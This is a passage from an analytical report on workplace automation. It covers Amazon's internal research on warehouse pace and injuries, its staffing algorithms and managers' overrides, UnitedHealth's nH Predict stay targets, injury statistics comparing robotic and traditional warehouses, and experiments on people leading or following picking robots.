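Developers can also change the machine. Miso later moved Flippy from the grill to the fryer, and in January 2025 it announced a version about half the size of the previous one, which it said a restaurant could install in a few hours. A smaller robot requires fewer changes to the kitchen's layout, but the announcement doesn't show how the robot affects the cooks who work around it.

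Newer kitchen systems are meant to change what staff say as well as how they move. In February 2026, Burger King announced a trial of Patty, a voice assistant in restaurant staff's headsets. Staff can ask it how to make an item, and it alerts managers when a machine breaks down or an ingredient runs out, which may spare people some walking and guesswork. It also listens for phrases such as "please" and "thank you" as a sign of friendly service. Burger King presented this as coaching, not as a way of scoring individuals. Staff can satisfy such a measure by learning the phrases, even if customers don't find the service any friendlier, and a trial that recorded only the phrases would not show whether service had improved.

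### What Amazon's analysts found about pace and injury

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots carry tall shelving units to a picker, who stands at a station and takes out the items a customer has ordered. The next unit often arrives immediately. The company records how many items each picker handles, and software flags the slowest for a disciplinary write-up. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

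Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they are based on what the team at a site is actually achieving in a given week. This protects workers from arbitrary targets, but if most pickers speed up to avoid a write-up, the expected rate rises, and a picker whose pace has not changed is now slow. This resembles the retraining loop in which a model learns from people who are already responding to it. Workers also do more than comply. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), based on two years of fieldwork with Amazon warehouse staff, documents how they react to imposed rates and managers' interventions, including by playing the system as a kind of game.

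Most of what the public knows about Amazon's own research on pace comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee. Senator Bernie Sanders, a persistent critic of the company, chaired the committee. The staff interviewed 135 people and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. Only eight were internal documents about that research, and the staff knew to ask for them only because an Amazon employee had mentioned the studies in a Washington State hearing. The staff received no emails or messages about the reasons for managers' decisions.

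Project Soteria, the larger study, examined why injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The company's analysts tested 42 variables using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees. Injury risk rose with the number of items a worker processed per hour, the total weight lifted, and customer demand at the site. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first write-up for slowness, which the analysts thought might reflect stress and fear of dismissal. Amazon had suspended such write-ups in March 2020, and the analysts concluded that the suspension had helped to reduce injuries. They also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

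The team asked to keep the suspension in place while it continued its research, and apparently to test more flexible time off at a few sites. Leadership refused both requests. It wanted more detailed proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity", according to the team's report of August 2020. In that report, the team calculated how fast people could work if injuries stayed constant. Pickers at robotic sites could go from 282 items an hour to 341, provided that Amazon filled every post, raised unpaid time off by more than 600% and issued far more write-ups. The team included the last condition even though the same report had linked write-ups to injuries.

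In October 2020, Amazon did adopt one of the team's proposals, sending automatic write-ups to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. It has since gone back to 5%.

A later trial suggested that safety and output need not conflict for long. For three months in 2021, some pickers at a Washington warehouse spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as muscle, tendon and joint injuries, fell by half. The pick rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was above its starting level. Because the trial was short and covered only one site, chance could explain much of the fall in injuries. Amazon has said that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

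### The second team

In 2022 the Soteria analysts proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelving unit reached a picker, which would have given workers short rests and reduced the number of repetitions. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to examine the evidence first.

Core AI reached the opposite conclusion. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that "frailty", a person's inherent likelihood of injury, might explain why the slower workers got hurt more. Core AI advised against the trial of slower robots, and Amazon cancelled the trial. The Senate staff pointed out that Amazon's own handbook defines ergonomics as "fitting the task to the human", and that explaining injuries by frailty reverses this principle.

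The frailty hypothesis is plausible, since a worker with a bad back may well be both slow and easily hurt, and any comparison of fast and slow workers has to allow for that. But Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not separate slow workers who later got hurt from workers who slowed down after an injury. For example, one man in Pennsylvania told the committee that he picked 212 items an hour before injuring his shoulder and 55 afterwards. Core AI also had no data on workers' target rates. It acknowledged that people facing a high target might rush and injure themselves, which is close to what Soteria had proposed.

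Soteria's findings have weaknesses as well. Staffing, orders, discipline and time off all changed within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, along with much else in people's lives, so it is hard to attribute the fall in injuries to any one of them. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified that the analysts had not controlled properly for such factors. The result on time off is based on reported injuries, and a worker with time off available might go home with a sore wrist and never report it. A third Amazon team found in 2022 that productivity and injuries were strongly correlated at one type of robotic warehouse but weakly or not at all at several other kinds of site, and could not explain the difference.

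A trial of slower robots at a few warehouses would have tested both theories. If frailty was the cause, longer gaps should have made little difference. Amazon cancelled the trial and kept the pace unchanged.

Amazon instead had newly hired workers attend short safety meetings every two weeks rather than once a month, and concluded that this reduced their musculoskeletal injuries. The meetings include videos on how to lift properly, but workers told the committee that nobody could lift that way and still make the required rate.

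### A limit on picks

Around 2021, Amazon staff working on Project Elderwand tried to establish how many picks a worker's lower back could withstand. They proposed a limit of 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or one every 16.7 seconds after subtracting two half-hour breaks. Pickers were already averaging 2,398 a shift, or one every 13.5 seconds of working time, and at some sites the figure could exceed 3,000.

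The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a reduction of 19.1%, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in direct proportion to repetitions. According to the same document, injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9% for every 100 extra items. If those are relative increases, the limit would lower the risk by only 3 to 4%. Limiting repetitions is a sensible precaution, but these figures leave its benefit very uncertain.

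To enforce the limit, the team wanted to build on software that already offered pickers a 30-second stretch or breathing exercise each hour. If a picker was working too fast, the screen would stop assigning items until they had rested. Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the company ran a small preliminary trial. It was designed to measure disruption to operations, with too few workers to detect any change in injuries. Amazon did not adopt the limit.

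In its public reply to the committee, Amazon wrote that the pilot had shown the intervention to be ineffective. A company witness had given a narrower reason at the Washington hearing, saying that the way the software sampled people's work left it unable to enforce the limit. That fault in the software does not show whether fewer picks would mean fewer back problems, and Amazon could have lowered the expected rate without new software.

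### Amazon's reply and the Washington ruling

Amazon rejects the committee's account as selective and outdated. It calls Soteria analytically unsound and says it never used the project. That is hard to reconcile with the temporary change to the write-up threshold, unless the company arrived at 3% by another route. Amazon also lists changes to equipment and software, including adjustable workstations and algorithms that direct people to pick and stow items between shoulder and mid-thigh height. It says the algorithms reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. These changes are modest, but they do adapt the system to the worker.

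Amazon mainly argues that deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing lost time by 75%. It attributes the extra speed to storing goods nearer to customers and removing steps on the way. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast workers were picking goods, and the two trends can't be used to determine whether a higher pick rate causes injuries. They are still evidence against the broader claim that Amazon can only deliver faster by injuring more people.

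Washington State's Department of Labor and Industries cited Amazon four times over warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner, alleging that fast, repetitive work endangered staff. In July 2024, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed the citations after a hearing that lasted a year, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Pfeifer found Amazon's safety programmes robust and saw no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs, according to a trade association's report, *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (Washington Retail, 2024). The board upheld the dismissal that October, and the department planned to take the case to superior court, according to *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (The Bend Bulletin, 2024). In December, Amazon settled a separate set of federal citations over ergonomic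 hazards, paying $145,000 and agreeing to company-wide measures.

The Washington ruling carries weight because the judge heard expert testimony from both sides, including criticism of Soteria, whereas the Senate staff worked largely from workers' accounts and a few documents. Still, the state's failure to prove its case about three warehouses does not show that the pace of work there was safe.

### When the managers are told where to put people

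Pickers have little say over their pace, but Amazon's managers traditionally had considerable say over who worked where. They used spreadsheets and experience to estimate how many people each station needed. From about 2014, engineers watched how the best spreadsheet users did this and automated it in a program called AutoFlow. Early versions sometimes recommended half an employee for one station and half for another. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2021 account of this change describes a warehouse in Kent, Washington, where executives told managers in 2019 to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes.

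Managers could override the program if something went wrong, but executives mostly wanted them to hold back. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". Shobe believed the team would have done better than the software, which at first overreacted to small shifts in demand, sending people to new stations and back a couple of hours later, but then improved. The episode supports the economists' view that firms must often bear an early loss, though here the workers sent back and forth bore part of it too.

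By 2026 Amazon was testing a more ambitious tool, Full Facility Load Balancing. Business Insider obtained internal documents about it and reported on them in June and July. The tool rechecks staffing roughly every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' summary, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputed both numbers, saying they came from hypothetical models.

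At one check every three minutes, a ten-hour shift contains 200 rounds of recommendations, compared with 40 under AutoFlow. No manager can weigh each of them and also run a department. A manager can either accept nearly everything or turn the tool off, and many tried to turn it off. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, is the fullest retelling of the July report. It describes managers who ignored recommendations, asked engineers to disable the controls and found other ways around the system. Shortly after the first test of enforcement, one manager demanded that Amazon switch it off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager switched it off within minutes.

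The managers complained that the software cut staff when package volume dipped briefly, pulled people out of areas with urgent work, and left some workers unable to take a new task while different systems caught up with each other. One manager blamed the automated moves for packages that kept circling the building instead of going out the first time. In a message quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), another asked whether the algorithm understood that "6 foot three Henry" was better at chasing down work than a small colleague of 67.

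That last message shows why overrides are hard to judge. A manager who knows the crew may save an older worker from a job that would injure her. But the manager may also be guessing from her age and size, and a program that ignores both could be fairer. Some of the resistance had little to do with catching errors. Managers wanted to keep extra people in their own areas to protect their output, and Amazon complained in its documents that some sites concealed hours by editing time records.

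Amazon's planners wrote that good recommendations were necessary but would not be enough, because manual changes and old habits could undermine even the best model. One planning document stated that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and the year's measures of success included fewer manual interventions in staffing, a target that also appears in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). The planners also argued that they could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement.

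They had a point, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. But if every recommendation is enforced, nobody learns what the manager would have achieved. A target for fewer interventions doesn't provide the missing comparison. Amazon could get it by enforcing the recommendations during some randomly chosen shifts, leaving managers free to override them in others, and comparing backlogs and injuries.

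Amazon's spokesperson called the premise of the July report incorrect. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software gave them better information. It described the quoted material as early planning notes and the Slack messages as comments from a handful of managers in a channel meant for constructive feedback. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* repeated both this defence and the plan for stricter controls in August. The roadmap Business Insider saw would gradually limit how far managers could depart from a recommendation. The defence and the reported plan can both be accurate, since a company may leave the final decision with managers during a pilot and intend to restrict it afterwards.

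### A prediction that became a target

At a health insurer, patients bear the consequences of a wrong recommendation. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide public health cover for older and disabled Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth managed members' care after they left hospital, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. A program called nH Predict compared each patient with records of millions of earlier patients and estimated how many days of care they would need.

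This kind of estimate can help a family plan for someone's return home. In November 2023, however, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had made it a performance target for staff. Internal documents showed the company wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days in 2023, down from 3% the year before. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

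On a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to a whole caseload, 25 such patients would have a combined margin of five days, and one patient who needed an extra week would exceed it. The employee would then have to end somebody else's care early or miss the target. A clinician who is certain that a patient cannot yet climb stairs may still hesitate, which is the third link in the chain from pressure to lost oversight.

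UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps to inform families and care providers, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This may well be a correct description of the formal procedure, but it doesn't address what staff stood to lose by departing from the guide.

Senate investigators later published figures that are consistent with STAT's account but do not prove it. In October 2024, the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The denial rate for skilled nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. These figures concern whether the insurer approved care, whereas the targets concerned how long care lasted. The insurer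 also changed other procedures in those years, so the figures do not show that the algorithm caused the rise.

Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and called this the algorithm's error rate. The figure may not reflect the error rate across all denials, because very few patients appeal and those with strong cases are more likely to do so. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims and allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The contract claim depends on whether the insurer let software make decisions after promising in its plan documents that clinicians would make them. Tunheim did not decide whether that had happened.

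The target also makes nH Predict's accuracy hard to judge, because the software will appear accurate if staff arrange for care to end near the predicted date. The number of patients who returned to hospital in the following month would be a better check.

### Who could afford to disagree

| Case | Who adapted | Who decided | What disagreement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaliBurger's grill | Cooks and store managers | The owner of the chain and the robot | Unknown |
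| Amazon picking | Pickers, to a rate and a stream of shelves | Amazon's operations and safety leaders | Write-ups and possible dismissal for working slower |
| Amazon staffing | Managers, partly, and the workers they moved | Central planners and engineers | Little during the pilot, with tighter limits planned |
| naviHealth | Staff who managed patients' care | naviHealth's managers | Discipline or dismissal, by former employees' accounts |

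In each case, the people who had to change had not chosen the system or its target. Objecting was much easier for some workers than for others. Amazon's managers had a chat channel with the engineers and could get a control switched off in minutes. An employee responsible for preventing injuries told the Senate committee that when he raised the speed of work with leaders, they laughed and answered that "the pace is what it is". A picker who thinks the pace is unsafe can slow down, but the software will record only the slower pace, not the reason for it.

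We do not know how common any of this is. CaliBurger made the news because its robot stopped after a day, and a kitchen where the cooks worked smoothly with the robot would have attracted fewer reporters. Feedback channels fill up with complaints even when most users are content. Former employees who speak to journalists are more likely than others to have left unhappy. Planning documents record what somebody intended, which may differ from what the company later did. The Soteria papers that became public are those that lawyers had used as exhibits.

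Internal papers have one advantage over interviews and press statements because their writers were not yet defending themselves to the public. Amazon's leaders turned down the first Soteria proposals because of concerns about productivity, and the criticism of the project's methods came two years later. That criticism, even if sound, is therefore a poor explanation of the original refusal.

The documents do not show how often people who disagreed with the systems were right. Amazon planned to count manual interventions and naviHealth measured departures from a predicted stay, but neither measure separates good overrides from bad ones. Either company could have checked a sample of overrides to see, for example, whether the packages went out on time or the patient coped at home.

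## Injury statistics from warehouses with and without robots

Amazon's internal papers contain a few analysts' conclusions about pace and injury. Injury logs cover many more sites. Amazon ran warehouses with and without robots in the same years, so outside researchers could use the logs to compare the two types of warehouse.

### How the robots change the job

In a warehouse without robots, pickers walk to the goods. Pickers at Amazon often walked 10 to 20 miles a day on hard concrete, according to Anway, a Harvard law student writing for the OnLabor blog. Goods-to-person robots bring racks of goods to the picker. Such systems date from 1987, and by 2019 Amazon used them in 26 of its roughly 175 centres, according to *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019).

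The robots remove most of the walking and much of the hauling, but also the pauses that walking provided between reaches. Anway cites a New York Times report that typical targets rose from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400, or from one item every 36 seconds to one every 9 to 12. The same shoulder and wrist now make at least three times as many movements, although workers' overall effort has not tripled, because walking used to take up much of the hour.

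The job also takes less time to learn with robots. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) studied a US online retailer under the pseudonym Sigma. An employee who wrote training materials there said that pickers could work with robots after an hour of instruction. The older methods took several weeks to learn, partly because pickers had to know where everything was.

### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

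The most careful comparison of injuries is Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025). Their data covered more than 140 US Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries.

In George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, severe injuries were those that caused people to miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but not time off. Because the labels are based on attendance, they are an imperfect guide to how much an injury hurt or how long it lasted. Repetition can also cause severe injuries. Anway describes a stower, a worker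 who fills the racks, who handled nearly 100,000 items in two months and was left with bulging discs and chronic pain that kept her largely out of work.

The rise in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. Burtch and colleagues attributed at least part of the rise to the faster pace of work at robotic sites. If repetition causes the strains, injuries should rise most when orders surge, because workers have less time between items while the building and the robots stay the same.

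They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to work at an older site, but some reported pick rates two to three times higher. Workers also found the job more repetitive, which led some to burn out and others to "zone out". People who post about their jobs are not a representative sample, though the pick rates they reported roughly match the targets reported by the New York Times. The remark about zoning out is the closest this research comes to oversight. A picker whose attention has drifted may well miss a damaged or wrongly labelled item, and an injury log would not record that mistake.

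### Did total injuries rise?

The two percentages apply to different starting numbers, so they cannot be added together. The abstract and the university's summary do not give those numbers, but we can calculate which mix of injuries would make the total rise. If a traditional site has S severe injuries and N non-severe ones, robots would prevent 0.40 × S severe injuries and add 0.77 × N non-severe ones, so the total would rise if N is more than 0.52 times S. The table shows what would happen to 100 injuries at a traditional site for different mixes.

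| Non-severe share at the traditional site | Severe injuries with robots | Non-severe injuries with robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 35 | 83 |
| 34% | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 50% | 30 | 89 | 119 |
| 80% | 12 | 142 | 154 |

Total injuries therefore rose unless severe injuries outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one at the traditional sites. Workers could still be better off with a higher total if the robots replaced broken legs with sore wrists, but only if the wrists healed.

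The total in the second row does not change, so robots need not have prevented or caused any injuries. Managers at robotic sites could have produced the same figures by finding light work for injured people whom managers elsewhere would have sent home. The peak-season pattern and the evidence on pace make it unlikely that this relabelling explains everything, but it could account for some of the 40%.

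### Why the published figures disagree

The Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a federation of labour unions, reports much worse figures. In the SOC data that Anway quotes, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its non-robotic sites, which implies a non-robotic rate of about 5.1. The investigative outlet Reveal had found a similar gap of 50% in internal records from more than 150 warehouses, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

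One group's finding that robots reduce serious injuries by 40% and the other's that they increase them by half conflict mostly because the groups define "serious" differently. Reveal counted injuries that required either days off or job restrictions, according to the copy of its investigation in the AI Incident Database, and the SOC counts the same way. Burtch and colleagues put most of the job restrictions in their non-severe group. The SOC's "serious" injuries are nearly all the injuries on record. In New York State in 2022, 95% of Amazon's recorded injuries led to changed duties or time off, according to *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023), a brief from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights.

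The SOC's 54% is therefore best compared with the last column of the table. The two results would agree if about 80% of injuries at traditional sites were non-severe. If the true share was closer to half, robots would account for a 19% rise, and the rest of the SOC's gap would have to come from other differences between the sites, which the SOC's comparison does not adjust for.

Amazon emphasises the injury measure most favourable to robots. Its safety reporting highlights injuries that cause lost time and leaves out those that lead to light duty, according to The Nation (2024). Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of lost-time injuries fell by 75% and its rate of all recordable injuries fell by 28%. If lost-time cases made up more than 37% of recordable injuries in 2019, the rate of the remaining injuries must have risen. Safer work could produce this pattern, and so could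 moving injured people to light duty sooner.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Amazon said that its rate of 6.5 injuries per 100 employees was similar to the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. But Amazon employs 79% of the people who work in such warehouses, so that average mostly reflects its own rate. NELP calculated a rate of 3.8 for the other large warehouses, which makes Amazon's rate 71% higher. Including Amazon raises the average to about 5.9 and reduces the gap to 10%. An Amazon representative replied that reporting categories are subjective and that competitors file their injuries under different codes.

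The choice of baseline year can also make a rise look like a fall. Amazon measures its progress from 2019, when its rates were high. The Washington Post, which Anway also cites, put the serious injury rate at Amazon's warehouses at 5.9 per 100 in 2020. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) put it at 6.6 in 2022, and its *Same Day Injury* (2024) put it at 6.1 in 2023. By these figures, the rate had not improved since 2020. But a 2020 baseline favors Amazon's critics, because the company suspended write-ups for slow work that spring, and its own Soteria analysts thought the suspension had reduced injuries.

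All these rates depend on what employers record. Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019) explains that federal rules require a company to record a work injury if it leads to days away from work, light duty, a significant diagnosis or treatment beyond first aid. An employer must therefore record a strained wrist if it gives the worker an easier job for a week, but not if it provides an ice pack and sends the worker back to the line. This gives some support to Amazon's complaint, made in reply to Reveal, that the recovery time it grants inflates its figures. It also gives managers under pressure to improve the figures a reason to offer first aid instead of lighter work.

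The logs omitted some injuries that should have been recorded. In 2015, inspectors from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found 26 cases missing from four months of records at one New Jersey warehouse, where employees said that supervisors discouraged reporting. Good Morning America reported that Amazon, replying to later citations over its records, acknowledged only that there "may have been small administrative errors".

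More injuries fall below the legal threshold for recording than meet it. Around Prime Day 2019, Amazon's recordable rate was just over 10 per 100 workers, but its rate for all injuries was almost 45, according to Axios' *Amazon's Prime Day is "major" driver of worker injuries, Senate report finds* (2024). Roughly three-quarters of the injuries that Amazon knew about therefore did not count in its official rate. In a survey reported by Day (2023), 51% of Amazon warehouse workers with more than three years' service said they had been injured there. At 6.5 recorded injuries per 100 workers a year, it would take about a decade for half of a workforce to get hurt. Unrecorded injuries may help to explain the difference, and injured workers may also have been keener to answer the survey.

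The SOC has an interest in the findings because its member unions want to organise warehouse workers. However, it calculates its rates from the figures Amazon submits to OSHA, so any underreporting by Amazon would make those rates too low.

### Robots, buildings or quotas

Robotic and traditional warehouses differ in more than their robots. In the working-paper version, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) list their method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences", which is designed to address this. Suppose injuries rise by 10 at traditional sites in December and by 30 at robotic ones. The extra 20 cannot come from anything that stays the same all year, such as a building's layout, because that would have raised injuries in November too. A third comparison, for example with another period or another group of workers, removes changes that would have happened at the robotic sites anyway.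 The method cannot remove the effect of some other change that affects the same sites at the same time as the robots do.

The age of the sites is another plausible explanation. Amazon put its robots mostly in its more modern centres, where more of the staff may have been new to the work and more easily hurt. That could account for a higher overall injury rate, but it does not easily explain why severe injuries fell. Sites that switched to robots provide better evidence because the building stays the same. Reveal found that the serious injury rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Tracy is a single site that reporters picked as an example, and Amazon's overall rate also rose by a third between 2016 and 2019, but a general rise of that size accounts for little of the increase at Tracy.

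Product mix is harder to dismiss because it could explain why robotic sites had fewer severe injuries but more non-severe ones. Robots carry racks best suited to small goods, so traditional sites probably handle more bulky items. Moving furniture can cause falls and crushed feet, while picking phone cases all day can cause sore wrists, with or without a robot. But a fixed difference in products would affect injuries in quiet weeks as well as busy ones, so it does not easily explain why the gap in non-severe injuries widened at peak times.

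Staffing changes at peak times. Anway reports that Amazon shipped more holiday items in 2018 than the year before, with 20% fewer seasonal workers. If robotic sites had more of that cut, the extra strain on the remaining workers could look like an effect of the robots.

Quotas raise a different problem, since robots may cause injuries by leading to higher quotas. When a robot brings the next rack at once, a worker can make 300 picks an hour, and a manager can then require that rate by writing up anyone who falls below it. Amazon's sites generally combined fast rack delivery with high targets, so comparing robotic and traditional sites measures the combined effect of the two. Pace explains part of the rise in injuries, but this does not show whether the robots or the targets set the pace. Anway blames management, pointing to the timers and the penalties for gaps between scans. Fortune (2025)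 reported that the robots had "at times" increased workers' targets, which suggests that the increase was not automatic.

By contrast, Sigma did not raise its quotas for workers with robots. Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 of its warehouses, where people did the same jobs with robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Neither productivity standards nor actual productivity differed significantly between the three groups. An employer can evidently install robots without demanding a faster pace. However, Sigma's robots also included models that travel alongside the picker, and its figures combine the two kinds.

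The robots did not make the work much easier either. Workers at Sigma's robotic sites reported about the same physical demands as workers who hauled carts that weighed hundreds of pounds when full. Among people who worked directly with robots, those at goods-to-person stations reported higher physical demands than those whose robots let them move around the building. Standing in one place and repeating the same reach may therefore be a strain regardless of the quota. Kowalski collected no injury data and studied only one company, whose managers may have had unrecorded reasons for putting robots where they did.

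To separate the robots' effect on injuries from the quota's, researchers would need to compare sites with the same robots but different quotas, or the same quota but different robot delivery speeds. Amazon proposed a trial of slower robots that would have allowed the second comparison, but cancelled it.

### A fleet of more than a million

The injury data that Burtch and colleagues used end in 2020. Amazon reported about 350,000 mobile robots in 2021. Its fleet passed one million in 2025, when robots assisted in some way with nearly 75% of its deliveries, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* that by November 2026 the fleet was well over a million and perhaps as large as 1.5 million, close to the number of people the company employs.

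Amazon's injury rates fell between 2019 and 2023 while its robot fleet grew several times over, which is evidence against a simple rule that more robots mean more injuries. But Amazon made other safety changes in those years, so the trend does not show that robots made the work safer. Amazon's serious injury rate in 2023 was still more than double that of other warehouses, at 6.1 per 100 workers compared with 3.0, according to the SOC. The SOC also found that injuries at Amazon rose by as much as 59% around its busiest periods. Neither finding separates sites with robots from those without.

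The robots have changed as well. Amazon says they handle heavy lifting and repetitive tasks, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers*. But most of them still move shelves and packages, and people do much of the difficult picking. BTW Media reports that Vulcan Pick, a robot that takes items off the shelves, completed 4,690 of 6,561 assigned requests, or about 71.5%, in a trial. If people take over the rest, their work may increasingly consist of handling awkward items, which could mean more variety or more strain.

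Amazon has also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements and, the company says, cuts their travel time by 10%. Amazon could use that saving to run fewer robots or to bring each rack to the picker sooner. If racks arrived sooner, pickers would lose some of the short waits that still give them a rest.

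## Experiments on who sets the pace and what remains when the AI is removed

In a laboratory, researchers can change how a robot behaves without changing how much work each person gets, or the reverse. Injury logs cannot separate these effects when the robot and the quota arrived together. Researchers can also take an AI system away and see how people manage without it, which few employers do on purpose. But most of these experiments are short, and participants cannot lose their jobs over a mistake.

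### Leading a robot or following it

In some warehouses, a robot carries crates from shelf to shelf while a person fills them. Either the robot follows the person, or the person follows the robot and starts picking when it stops. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster (2021) compared the two arrangements in *In Control or under Control?*. Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues (2024) later used the same design in *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom*. They summarise the 2021 study as finding that people who led were 8.3% more productive on average, while people who followed made 0.66 fewer errors every 20 minutes. They also note that experiments of this kind, including those by Pasparakis's team in Rotterdam, often have only 27 to 60 participants.

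Whether leading or following is better depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose a follower picks 50 items in 20 minutes. Leading would add about four picks and two-thirds of an error, so it is worthwhile as long as correcting an error takes less time than about six picks. That might be true for socks but would not be for medicines.

*Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (MHL News, 2024) quotes the 8.3% figure from a Harvard Business Review article, *Warehouse and logistics automation works better with human partners* (de Koster and Roy, 2024), which attributes it only to "an experiment with collaborative robots". The figure almost certainly comes from the 2021 experiment, since de Koster worked on both and the number and the comparison are the same. It is an average from one set-up and may not apply to others. The team's own university, Rotterdam School of Management,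 says more cautiously that leading is more productive in many cases and that the difference depends on the picker's personality. The MHL News passage does not mention the errors.

Pasparakis's doctoral thesis, *Leader-follower relationships in technologically advanced operations* (2023), includes a separate study of satisfaction. In *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers* (2023), Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster found that introducing the robot raised pickers' job satisfaction whether they led it or followed it, but more when they followed. Following also raised their self-esteem, and both arrangements made them more confident about working with robots.

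This does not fit easily with de Koster and Roy's explanation of the productivity result, which relies on self-determination theory. The theory holds that people are more motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. If autonomy made the leaders faster by motivating them, one would expect them to be the more satisfied group as well. They may have been faster for a practical reason, such as being able to set off for the next shelf without waiting for a vehicle.

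The reason people enjoy following more is less clear. A robot that finds the way leaves the picker with less to remember, and following it may be pleasant while it is still new. Neither reason would necessarily hold after a year of ten-hour shifts. The result does show that people don't always resent a machine that goes first. It also fits the old survey in which industrial workers split evenly between preferring machine-paced work and preferring to set their own pace.

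### When the workload triples

Hosseini and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 352 students at a Dutch vocational school for shipping and transport. Their average age was 18, about half had never picked orders, and 93% had never worked with a guided vehicle. Each student walked a fixed route through four aisles with 162 storage locations. Half led the vehicle and half followed it, and within each half some had to pick 77 products and others 231. The vehicle ran a preprogrammed route at the same speed for everyone, although the students who led it believed it was tracking them.

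Afterwards the students rated their boredom from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pick as correct only if both the product and the quantity were right.

| Workload | Boredom, leading | Boredom, following | Correct picks, leading | Correct picks, following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 products | 1.88 | 2.55 | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| 231 products | 1.89 | 2.17 | 92.5% | 81.3% |

Tripling the workload made almost no difference to the students who led. It made those who followed less bored but more than doubled their share of wrong picks, from 8.5% to 18.7%. A manager who surveyed these followers only about boredom would have concluded that the heavier workload suited them.

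The vehicle moved on only after the student had tapped the screen to confirm a pick, so followers could take as long as they needed at each shelf. In Hurrell and Colligan's scheme for machine-paced jobs, the vehicle chose the next task and the student controlled how long it lasted. Followers still reported a heavier workload than leaders who had the same number of products to pick, which suggests that people can feel paced by a machine even when it waits for them.

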